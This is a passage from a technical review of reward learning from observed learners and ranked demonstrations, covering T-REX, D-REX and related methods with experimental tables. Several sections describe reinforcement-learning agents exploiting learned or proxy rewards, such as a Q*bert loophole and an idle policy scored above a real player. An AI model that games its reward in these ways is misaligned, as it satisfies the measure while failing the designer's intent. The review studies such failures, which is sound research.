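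In a grid with five kinds of terrain, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the reward weights from agents trained with four learning algorithms, including Q-learning. Jacq's method failed on the agent that used plain policy gradients. Ramponi's gradient method also succeeded on Hopper, but that comparison favours it because it had to weight only two sensible features (forward movement and the size of the motor commands), while Jacq's method had to fit a neural network.

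In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) represented the reward with a neural network instead of hand-picked features. A learner that changes its policy after every rollout leaves only one rollout per policy, which is too little to estimate the policy. They therefore pooled rollouts into bundles of 15 consecutive ones, fitted one policy to each bundle, and trained the reward network to explain how the policy parameters changed between bundles. Larger bundles hold more data but mix policies that differ more. On a 7 by 7 grid, an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8, about the same as the original agent's 57.5, and the first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares the learner rarely visited.

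Their theory supports the method less convincingly than this experimental success does. The bound on the policy error contains the term $4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the bundle size and $\epsilon$ limits the difference between consecutive policies. With their values of $B = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, this term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00002. The method also requires the learning rate and update rule to be known.

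### What an observer can and cannot guarantee

These methods all depend on a detailed model of the learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies what remains possible with weaker assumptions. Its simplest setting has one state, a set of actions with fixed rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ rounds. The learner sees the reward for each action it takes, while the observer sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function in every round.

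Suppose first that the learner is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average regret per round goes to zero. Regret is the total reward lost compared with taking the best action every time. The observer can then find good actions by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to everything else. Acting on that estimate means copying the learner one round late, so the observer loses at most 1 more than the learner. If the learner's regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the observer loses at most 101, or about 1% of the reward available. With many states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

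Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude, however, that no algorithm can guarantee to recover the reward values from a no-regret learner. A learner that takes action 1 in every round has no regret if the rewards of the two actions are 1 and 0, or if both are 0.5. The observer sees the same record in both cases, but the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance. Any single estimate must therefore miss one of them by at least 0.35, and more rounds don't help. No algorithm can guarantee to match the learner's Boltzmann policy either, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$ and a larger $\beta$ means less random choice.

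This is a worst-case result, and particular no-regret learners can reveal a great deal. Guo and colleagues studied one that tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls below the best average by more than a shrinking margin, so the time at which it drops an option reveals how much worse that option is than the best. With their margin and 10,000 rounds, an option dropped after 100 tries is about 0.86 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,000 tries is about 0.27 worse. But a learner that explores at random for a fixed time and then commits to the best option doesn't reveal the options' values, because the gaps between them don't affect when it stops exploring. Guo and colleagues also prove that for every kind of learner, the error in an option's estimated value cannot in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times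 the learner tried it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a positive result for values by assuming a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy. In each round the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using its current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. The observer counts how often each action has occurred so far and calculates

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \text{average of } \log p_t \text{ over all actions}\Big) + \text{constant},$$

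where $p_t(a)$ is the share of rounds in which the learner chose $a$.

The guarantee requires the observer to know $\beta$, which must stay fixed, and the sum of all the rewards, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what the learner does. It also requires the learner's total estimation error to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every action, and the bound becomes very loose when some action is rare, because the smallest action probability is in the denominator. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt T$ and no action becomes too rare, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$. With many states, a similar result holds for action values, which include later rewards, but it gives little weight to states the learner seldom visits.

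Rare actions are often the ones that matter most for safety. In the earlier example, an agent chose between $a$, $b$ and $c$, with rewards of 1, −100 and 0. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ would almost never choose $b$ once it had learned the task. If it tried $b$ once in 10,000 rounds, the averaging formula would estimate the reward of $b$ as about 9 below that of $a$, when the true gap is 101. An observer would learn that $b$ is bad but greatly underestimate how bad.

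The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues come out the same with one state and with many:

| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Learner converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy | No guarantee possible | Conjectured |
| Reward values (action values with many states) | No guarantee possible | Guaranteed under the conditions above |

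Estimating the values is not an open problem, and with one state, accurate estimates lead to good choices: if no value is off by more than $e$, acting on the estimates loses at most $2e$ per round. The conjectures about finding the best action, which are still open, would add a bound that depends on $\beta$, the number of actions and $T$, but not on the smallest probability, which makes the averaging result so loose.

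### The reward it trained on

Even a perfect observer can learn about the true rewards only indirectly, because a learner acts on its current beliefs about them (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026). If bad luck makes a good option look poor, the learner will avoid it, and its actions will reveal the mistaken belief. For a family of learners that choose randomly, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs, *Learning from a Bandit Learner* shows how to exactly recover the reward gaps the learner believes exist between options. The observer must know the choice probabilities and a few details of the learner's statistical model.

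Estimating the reward becomes unstable as the learner settles on one option. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, an agent that chooses the better of two actions 99.9% of the time has a gap of 6.9 between their values, and at 99.99% the gap is 9.2. A hundred observations are too few to distinguish these two rates. The last checkpoints of a run may therefore be the least informative about how much worse the alternatives are, even if they show the best behaviour.

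The more serious gap is between the training reward and what the designer wanted. If the engineer of the two-parameter robot had rewarded bounce by mistake, the parameters would change by 0.1 and 0.3, and least squares would correctly give weights of 0 for distance and 1 for bounce. Distance would also rise by about 0.5 in this update, so the later rollout would be better by the engineer's own standard and a time-based label would be right. But the recovered reward would still be the mistaken one, and an agent that optimised it fully might end up bouncing on the spot.

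A better method can't fix this, because the update rule doesn't depend on the designer's intention. Suppose two engineers both train on bounce, one because she wants a bouncy robot and the other because he thinks bounce is a good proxy for speed. If they use the same starting point and the same random numbers, they get identical checkpoints. Nothing computed from those checkpoints can show which engineer wanted what, and more data only makes the observer more certain of the proxy.

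Recovering a flawed reward can still be useful if someone reads it. An engineer who thought the robot was learning to run would see from weights of 0 and 1 that something was wrong. The harm comes from training another agent on the recovered reward without checking it, on the assumption that the reward must be good because later behaviour was better.

### When the order tells anyone something new

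Inferring an agent's training reward from the order of its checkpoints is more useful when the observer lacks the reward or has it in a form that is hard to use. Whoever trained the agent already has the reward, so the inference would only give them back a formula they wrote, with estimation errors added.

The simplest case is watching someone else's agent learn. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends Jacq's problem to several agents that learn at the same time. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang et al., 2025) shows that a player in a repeated game can recover an opponent's payoffs if the opponent's learning algorithm belongs to a sufficiently narrow known class. Old experiments can be used in the same way. Guo and colleagues simulated an algorithm that searches for the charging method that makes a battery last longest, and estimated the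 lifetimes under 20 methods from the sequence of tests alone. In all these cases the observer learns the other party's goal, which is a good goal for the observer's own agent only if both parties want the same thing.

When a person is still learning what they like, nobody has written down their reward, and it may be what the designer wants to know. The difficulty is in modelling how the person learns. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that sees a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed the results, and that can replace a choice with its own. A natural strategy is to pick whatever the person picks most often. This works for someone who knows their preferences and sometimes chooses by mistake. It can fail permanently for someone who is still learning, because one disappointing first try may put them off the best option.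 The robot then keeps choosing an inferior one, and the person never gets the experience that would change their mind.

Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn well are not always the easiest to learn from. Someone who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure does badly alone, because they abandon good options after a single failure. But each choice reveals whether the last one succeeded, so a robot that understands the rule can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

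The remaining case is an owner who has the reward but finds it too sparse to train on. *M3HF* (2025), which is about teams of agents, notes that agents may fail to learn a good policy from a known reward because it is sparse or complex. A board game, for example, might give 1 for a win and 0 for every earlier move. Jacq's formula turns a record of learning into a denser signal, since $\log \pi_2(a \mid s)$ differs from move to move even where the game's own reward is always 0. T-REX with time-based labels can do something similar by spreading a ranking of whole rollouts over their individual states. Neither method adds information about what the owner wants, and neither can help if the learner has never won a game, because its updates then contain no information about what winning requires. But the owner can still check whether an agent trained on the denser reward plays better by counting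 its wins.

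## Simulated control and games: rollouts ranked by training time

Jacq's formula and the gradient methods require a model of how the learner updates its policy. T-REX requires only a ranking of the recordings, so it also works when the learner's algorithm is unknown. Brown and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where they could score the final policy with the true reward. They ranked nearly all the recordings by true return, and also tried ranking by training time, but only in the robot experiments.

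### From checkpoints to a new policy

The robot experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. In each, a PPO agent trained on the true reward, and every saved checkpoint produced a rollout. Brown and colleagues kept only the worst rollouts by true return and grouped them into overlapping sets, which they call stages. HalfCheetah's three stages hold the worst 9, 12 and 24 rollouts, Hopper's three hold the worst 9, 12 and 18, and Ant's two hold the worst 12 and 40.

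Nine rollouts make only 36 pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network, but cutting the rollouts into snippets provides more. A rollout of 1,000 steps contains 951 snippets of 50 steps, so a single pair of rollouts offers about 900,000 pairs of snippets. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 snippet pairs at random and labeled each according to the order of the rollouts its snippets came from. The network gets more varied training data this way, but the labels still come from only 36 comparisons.

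With so little data, a network can easily fit chance features of particular recordings. Brown and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of five reward networks, each on different random pairs, and averaged their outputs. Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so one network's outputs may vary ten times as much as another's and dominate the average. Dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation prevents this.

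Finally, PPO trained a new policy on the averaged reward plus a penalty for strong motor commands. The penalty comes from the simulator's reward, so the new policy received a small part of the true reward directly. This was not the important part, since policies trained on the penalty alone never moved forward.

### Robots ranked by age

For the time-based test, Brown and colleagues sorted the same rollouts by when the PPO agent had produced them. The table gives the distance each resulting policy covered, averaged over five training runs with five rollouts each. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a competing method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

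| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true-return order | T-REX, time order | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 7.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 8.42 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 26.28 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 8.09 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 10.99 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 12.63 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 0.95 |
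| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 5.84 |

With time-based labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. It also went further than T-REX with true-return labels in four of them, so on these tasks ranking rollouts by training time worked about as well as ranking them by true return.

Some of the seven wins are less meaningful than others. On HalfCheetah stage 3, the time-based policies had a standard deviation of 57.43, against 3.84 with true-return labels, so some runs fell well below the higher average. On Ant stage 1, the time-based policies averaged 5.55 with a standard deviation of 5.86, while a PPO agent with the true reward covers 182, so the time-based policies hardly learned to walk.

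T-REX with the time-based order failed on Ant stage 2, with a drop from 54.64 to 1.28. The order can't be the main cause, because T-REX reached only 7.34 with the correct order. Brown and colleagues attribute that result to a weaker correlation between learned and true returns on Ant. The recordings did contain usable information, since BCO, a method that infers the demonstrator's actions from the states and copies them, covered 26.56.

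Brown and colleagues write that the time-based policies outperform BCO and GAIL everywhere except Ant stage 2. Their table shows a second exception, Hopper stage 3, where GAIL scores 12.63 and T-REX scores 11.17. They should have mentioned it, although the lead is small next to GAIL's standard deviation of 3.66, and GAIL had the demonstrator's actions while T-REX had only states.

In videos of HalfCheetah, the original agent learned to crawl first and only later tried to move upright. T-REX policies trained on the worst nine rollouts also crawled, but faster. With the 24 rollouts of stage 3, T-REX learned a gait that Brown and colleagues call near-optimal, though its distances are about three quarters of the 199 that PPO reaches with the true reward. The learned reward favoured more of whatever had been improving across the rollouts, and the policies trained on it also picked up the demonstrator's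 way of moving.

### Atari games ranked by score

The Atari results are the better-known part of the paper, and none of them used training time. For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues recorded twelve complete playthroughs from successive PPO checkpoints and ranked them by true score. The checkpoints were normally 50 updates apart. For Seaquest they used every fifth update, because PPO became good so quickly, and for Enduro they started at update 3,100, because the agent scored nothing during the first 3,000. These sensible choices depend on knowing the score. Without it, somebody ranking Enduro checkpoints by age might have ranked only checkpoints from a period when nothing improved.

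The reward network's input was the screen, four frames at a time, so Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of remaining lives. Otherwise the network could have learned to rank the recordings very well by counting the digits of the score, without learning anything about how to play. In some games they also hid other indicators, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the number of remaining enemies in Beam Rider.

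Brown and colleagues also changed how they cut the snippets. After choosing one from the worse game, they took the snippet from the better game at the same point or later. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a poor player at the end of a game has cleared more bricks than a good player at the start. They found that the rule improved performance, and suggest that it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. The rule therefore adds a second assumption about time, that later within a game is better.

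The next table gives the scores after 50 million frames of PPO training on the learned reward. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which crowdworkers ranked the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
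| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, whereas an earlier method that collected comparisons during training used about 3,400 labels. That method scored higher on several games, including 35,000 on Hero, but it started from far better demonstrations. Each reported score comes from the best of three training runs. Choosing the best run requires the true score, so a designer without it should expect somewhat lower scores.

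T-REX failed completely only in Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, destroying enemies and rescuing people. The learned reward extrapolated poorly there. The same weakness appeared when Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by score. T-REX beat the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell short in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600), which also involve mazes and competing objectives.

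### How many labels can be wrong

Time-based labels will always contain some errors, so Brown and colleagues tested how many T-REX can tolerate. On Hopper stage 1, they started from the correct order and repeatedly swapped neighbouring rollouts at random, with nine runs at each level of error. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong, then declined gradually.

Stage 1 has nine rollouts, which form 36 pairs, so 15% is five or six wrong labels. Each swap reverses one pair, and the first few swaps reverse rollouts with similar returns. This imitates uneven learning fairly well, but it is not a good test of a collapse. If the last of nine checkpoints were the worst instead of the best, a time-based order would mislabel all eight pairs that include it, or 22% of the total. Those errors would also be consistent, since each would favor the failed policy's behavior.

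The crowdworkers' judgments are a less artificial test. After Brown and colleagues removed ties and unsure votes, 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs remained for each game. They report accuracies of 63% to 88% in their text, but that range leaves out Enduro, which is at 58.6% in their table.

T-REX still beat the best recording in five of eight games, but pairwise accuracy was clearly a poor predictor of the final score across games. T-REX failed on Pong and Hero with nearly 80% accuracy, yet succeeded on Beam Rider with 63.0%. It failed on Enduro with 58.6%, though the labels for Enduro and Beam Rider were similar. Both games had 34 correct labels, while Beam Rider had 20 wrong and Enduro had 24. Four extra errors seem too few to explain the difference between 3,457 points on Beam Rider and none on Enduro. Enduro was also harder from the start. Even with perfect labels, training on short snippets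 scored no points, and Brown and colleagues had to use whole games with most of the frames removed. There is no single error rate below which T-REX reliably beats the best recording.

### Rewards for lasting longer

In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed. No recording contained such a frame, so the network had extrapolated beyond the recordings as intended. Pong and Q*bert are less reassuring about what the networks learned, even though both count among the seven successes.

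Pong is a table-tennis game that ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. All twelve recordings were losses, by 15.6 points on average and by 6 at best. Brown and colleagues report that the learned reward was highest for long games without a significant win or loss. This is probably because heavy defeats end quickly and narrow ones take longer, so among losing games, the longer ones tend to be better played. But big wins are also short, so the relationship reverses once the agent starts winning, which it never does in the recordings. The policy ended up close to a draw, at −2.

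A later experiment shows how strong this preference can be. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) reused the twelve recordings per game for Bayesian REX, a version of T-REX that produces many plausible rewards instead of one. Policies trained on the average of these rewards beat the best recording in all five games tested. The researchers then used the same rewards to evaluate a policy that never does anything.

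In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the idle policy scored 0 but had a predicted return of 102.5, while a partly trained agent that scored 2,587 points had a predicted return of 57.6. The idle policy's game ran for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and the partly trained agent's lasted 2,965. The partly trained agent earned about 19 times as much learned reward per step, but the idle policy's game was 34 times as long. PPO discounts distant rewards, so game length matters less in training than in these totals, which may be why agents trained on such rewards still played well.

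The rewards rank games much better when the games are equally long. The researchers recorded four human games of exactly 1,000 steps each, including one in which the player moved and fired convincingly but tried not to hit anything. The predicted returns ranked all four correctly, placing that game below one by a player who tried to play well but did poorly. So the network had learned something about shooting enemies, along with an unintended bonus for staying in the game.

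Disagreement among the plausible rewards is one possible warning sign. For the idle Beam Rider policy, the most pessimistic 5% of them predicted −1,557 or less, far below any real player. In Breakout, however, the same check ranked an idle policy that never released the ball above an excellent policy that scored 401 points. Their pessimistic values were 1.0 and −370, presumably because the excellent policy reached bricks that no recording had touched. Adding one rollout of each policy, ranked correctly against the others, corrected both estimates. Training order could not have supplied those labels, since neither rollout came from the original agent's training.

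In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, changing the colour of its steps, while being chased by a snake called Coily. PPO found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily over the edge, which none of the recordings showed. The resulting score of 32,346 overstates how well the learned reward extrapolated, because the reward predicted the quality of better games poorly. The score doubled with crowd labels, even though a quarter of them were wrong. The score seems to depend less on how well the reward captures the game than on whether PPO happens to find the trick.

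### The observed agent already had the true reward

The setup of the robot experiments nearly guaranteed that later rollouts would be better, a limitation that matters more than any of these scores. The time-based labels came from an agent that was training on the true reward, with a competent algorithm, while it was still improving.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* (2021), a researcher's explanation of T-REX, describes ranking by time in training history as an easy way to test noisy rankings. That description is fair, since the time order here is the true order with some errors added. The robot results therefore show that T-REX can work despite uneven learning, but they provide no evidence that time in training is a good label when the training reward itself is in doubt.

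A more demanding test would train the observed HalfCheetah on leg speed, rank its rollouts by training time and measure how far a T-REX policy travels. Another would continue recording after the agent's performance peaked. The choice of the worst rollouts also relied on true returns, but this probably made the time-based test harder because it narrowed the differences between rollouts, making errors in the time order more likely.

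People learning a task would be a more interesting source. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a person who demonstrates a task to a robot and gets quicker as they learn how it moves. The study finds evidence that treating such a person's behaviour as fixed is harmful. It also points out that people who rank demonstrations may misunderstand the instructions at first, so their labels can change over time. The human Atari recordings cannot show whether a person's progress reveals their aims, because Brown and colleagues sorted them by score and not by when the players made them.

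### Later uses took their order from elsewhere

Researchers have used the T-REX loss widely since 2019, but mostly with labels other than training order. In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues mention watching a learner improve as a possible source of preferences, but they use true scores. D-REX, also by Brown and colleagues, applies the same loss to rollouts ranked by how much noise was added. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) generates rollouts by adding noise but labels them with the true reward. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) lists ways to obtain ranked rollouts for a surgical robot, including human comparisons and added noise but not training order.

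These studies provide more evidence on the second half of the method, learning a policy from a ranking. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable results in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, where they ran T-REX as a baseline for their own method. They sorted 100 demonstrations from a suboptimal PPO policy in each of five tasks into four levels of quality. T-REX beat the average demonstration at balancing a pole on a cart (a return of 199 against 116), in Hopper (1,335 against 858) and in HalfCheetah (1,017 against 686). It did far worse than the average demonstration at landing a spacecraft (−171 against 113) and with the two-legged Walker2d (20 against 891). With human demonstrations of the landing task, it scored −569 against 173.

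T-REX beat the best demonstration in the set only at pole balancing, by 199 to 194. One reason may be that these sets contained much better behaviour than those in the original experiments. In 2019 the best Hopper demonstration in stage 1 covered 3.7 out of a possible 16 or so, which left much room for improvement. Shah and colleagues' best Hopper demonstration had a return of 3,441, about four times the average. Shah and colleagues also tried replacing the raw observations with a few hand-picked quantities such as speed and angle. This raised the landing score from −171 to 195, though Walker2d only reached 90.

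In the pole-balancing task, the T-REX policy kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. The true return didn't count this movement. Shah and colleagues argue that the demonstrator might find it unacceptable, and a person watching would have noticed it at once.

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, applied T-REX to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn from a fixed collection of recordings without any new attempts. They fitted a reward to ranked rollouts, used it to score every recorded step, and trained a policy on those scores with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. They ranked the rollouts by true returns, but could have tried ranking by training time on some of the collections, which record an agent's own training history.

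On twelve collections of robot data, TROFI's normalised scores totalled 1,017, against 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward. Sestini and colleagues traced the advantage to how easily the algorithm could estimate future returns, so it doesn't show that the learned reward was a better goal. On one HalfCheetah collection, they improved the true reward's results just by rescaling it. TROFI needed few rankings, and ten ranked rollouts were enough for one Hopper collection.

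They also tested errors by randomly swapping the positions of 20% of the ranked rollouts. On a HalfCheetah collection, the score fell from 92.5 to 90.0. By a rough count, moving a fifth of the rollouts at random reverses about one pair in eight, so this result is consistent with the 15% tolerance on Hopper but doesn't show tolerance of a higher error rate. In a 3D video game, the score fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but giving every step a constant reward scored 33.1 and imitating the agent that had produced the recordings scored 33.8, so we can learn almost nothing about the ranking from that test.

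On Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks, TROFI totalled 128 and copying totalled 707. Training on the true reward did no better than TROFI, at 124, so the low score was mainly due to the algorithm that trained the policy. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) found a similar gap between a good reward and a good policy when it trained T-REX on rollouts ranked by an automatic similarity score. Predicted returns matched true returns well in four of five tasks, but the resulting policies beat copying in only two.

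Some researchers use time within a single rollout as the label, much as the Atari snippet rule did. *Rank2Reward* (2024) assumes that later frames in an expert's video are better than earlier ones, because the expert is getting closer to finishing the task. This requires an expert, but it does not depend on anyone's training having gone well. The paper shows that a policy can exploit the resulting measure of progress, and constrains the policy to prevent this. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) also labels segments by progress, measured against a demonstration, and warns that relying on only one demonstration may penalise a robot that completes the task in another equally valid way.

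T-REX has no comparable constraint. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that T-REX keeps the reward fixed while the policy changes, and as the policy changes, the agent may reach states that no demonstration contains. More checkpoints from the same training run would help only if the original agent had visited those states.

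## Simulated control and robots: rollouts made worse on purpose

Time-based labels require a record of the demonstrator's training, which most demonstrators don't leave. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) requires only demonstrations, which can all be about equally good. It generates worse examples itself by adding random actions.

### From one demonstration to a hundred ranked rollouts

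D-REX starts with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Brown and colleagues then run this clone at several noise levels, rank the less noisy rollouts higher, fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss, and train a new policy on that reward with PPO.

The demonstrators were PPO agents that Brown and colleagues had stopped training early. Each robot task started with one demonstration of 1,000 steps, and each Atari game started with ten demonstrations. The games used 20 rollouts at each of five noise levels, for a total of 100 rollouts to rank, the same number as in the robot tasks.

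The table gives true scores. The last column shows a control test in which Brown and colleagues trained PPO on a reward of 1 for every step survived. They ran this test only on the games.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,072.0 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
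| Breakout | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,013.8 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, and it didn't need a good clone to do so. On HalfCheetah, the clone scored far below the demonstration, so the labels only ranked bad running above worse running. The new policy still scored five times as high as the demonstrator.

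The D-REX scores are averages over 20 rollouts from the best of three training runs. On Hopper, the standard deviation was 1,574, about three quarters of the average, so even the best policy was unreliable. GAIL did better on Hopper, with an average of 2,700 and a standard deviation of 692.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, ran D-REX again with their own demonstrations and averaged over three training runs instead of picking the best. D-REX still beat the best demonstration on HalfCheetah, 1,724 to 1,129, but not on Hopper, where it scored 1,316 and the best demonstration scored 1,319. It beat the best demonstration in only three of six Atari games: Beam Rider, Breakout (234 to 230) and Q*bert.

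### A reward for staying alive

Those are the same three games in which the plain survival reward beat the best demonstration in the original experiments. That control mattered because, for Atari, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a sigmoid to limit its scale, which made every step's reward positive. A longer game therefore earned more reward, whatever happened in it.

D-REX outscored the survival reward in every game except Pong, so it learned more than to reward survival. The clearest evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can make a game last indefinitely by doing nothing. The survival reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX beat the best demonstration in both. In Seaquest, the learned reward was lowest one frame before a shark destroyed the player's submarine, which is a sensible penalty and more specific than a survival bonus.

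Q*bert should not count as evidence either way. The D-REX policy used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and an agent rewarded only for survival scored 17,074, so a high score there doesn't require any information from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues exclude Q*bert from their reported average gain of 39% over the best demonstration in the Atari games. That average counts Pong as a loss of 168%, but percentage changes mean little for a score that can be negative. Without Pong, the average gain is 81%, and more than half of it comes from Beam Rider.

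D-REX also used a little human input. At first, PPO sometimes learned to stay at the start screen and collect small rewards forever. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them below everything else, which they acknowledge adds some knowledge of the task. That ranking is a human preference label. It is reasonable for a video game, but it would be wrong for a task in which the safest action is to wait.

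### The middle of three noise levels

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. Take three rollouts with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The middle return appears in two terms of the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \log\sigma(r_2 - r_3).$$

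Raising $r_2$ makes the second term smaller and the first larger. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ stay fixed, the total is lowest when $r_2$ is halfway between them. The noise levels don't appear in the formula, so the middle rollout gets the same return whether its noise level was 50% or 1%.

The 1% example exaggerates the problem. The proof assumes the three returns can vary independently, but in D-REX one network produces all three by adding up rewards for states. Rollouts with 0% and 1% noise pass through much the same states, so the network can't easily give them very different returns. The objection is stronger when the noise levels are far enough apart for the network to distinguish them every time. The loss then favours whatever changes by equal amounts from one level to the next. A robot's jerkiness may increase this evenly, while the distance it covers may drop suddenly once there is enough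 noise to make it fall. The loss could therefore favour jerkiness over distance even though both rank the rollouts correctly.

Chen and colleagues measured how return actually falls in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. It followed an S-shaped curve,

$$g(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level, $c$ sets the height of the drop, $k$ its steepness, $x_0$ its position and $y_0$ the level of the whole curve. With $c = 10$, $k = -20$, $x_0 = 0.3$ and $y_0 = 0$, for example, the return is 9.98 without noise, 7.3 at a noise level of 0.25 and only 0.18 at 0.5. Equal gaps between levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 would put the middle return at about 5.

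The S-curve fitted the measurements with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.996, against 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The close fit is weak evidence for the Atari games, because a curve with four adjustable parameters is almost certain to fit five noise levels closely. The robot tasks are a real test because they had 20 levels. But Chen and colleagues added the noise to fully trained policies, and the performance of a policy cloned from a poor demonstrator may decline differently as noise increases.

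### Fitting the curve before the reward

Their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates the curve and then fits a reward to it. It requires a rough initial reward, which comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In AIRL, a policy learns to behave like the demonstrator while a second network learns to tell the two apart, and part of that network serves as a reward for demonstrator-like behaviour.

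In phase 1, SSRR adds noise to the AIRL policy and records rollouts, scoring each one with the rough reward. In phase 2, it fits the S-curve to those scores, which smooths out their errors. In phase 3, it trains a new reward network to make each rollout's total match the curve at that rollout's noise level:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t) - g(\eta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

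An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the new reward.

SSRR shares two weaknesses with D-REX. All rollouts at the same noise level get the same target, even if one was lucky and another fell over at once. An S-curve also goes in only one direction, so it can't describe a task in which a little noise helps and a lot hurts.

AIRL trains its reward to evaluate only the current policy, so the reward may be wrong for much noisier ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise to the policy during AIRL training, and call this version Noisy-AIRL. They tested D-REX and SSRR on rollouts from all three sources. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials.

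| Source of the rollouts | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Clone | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
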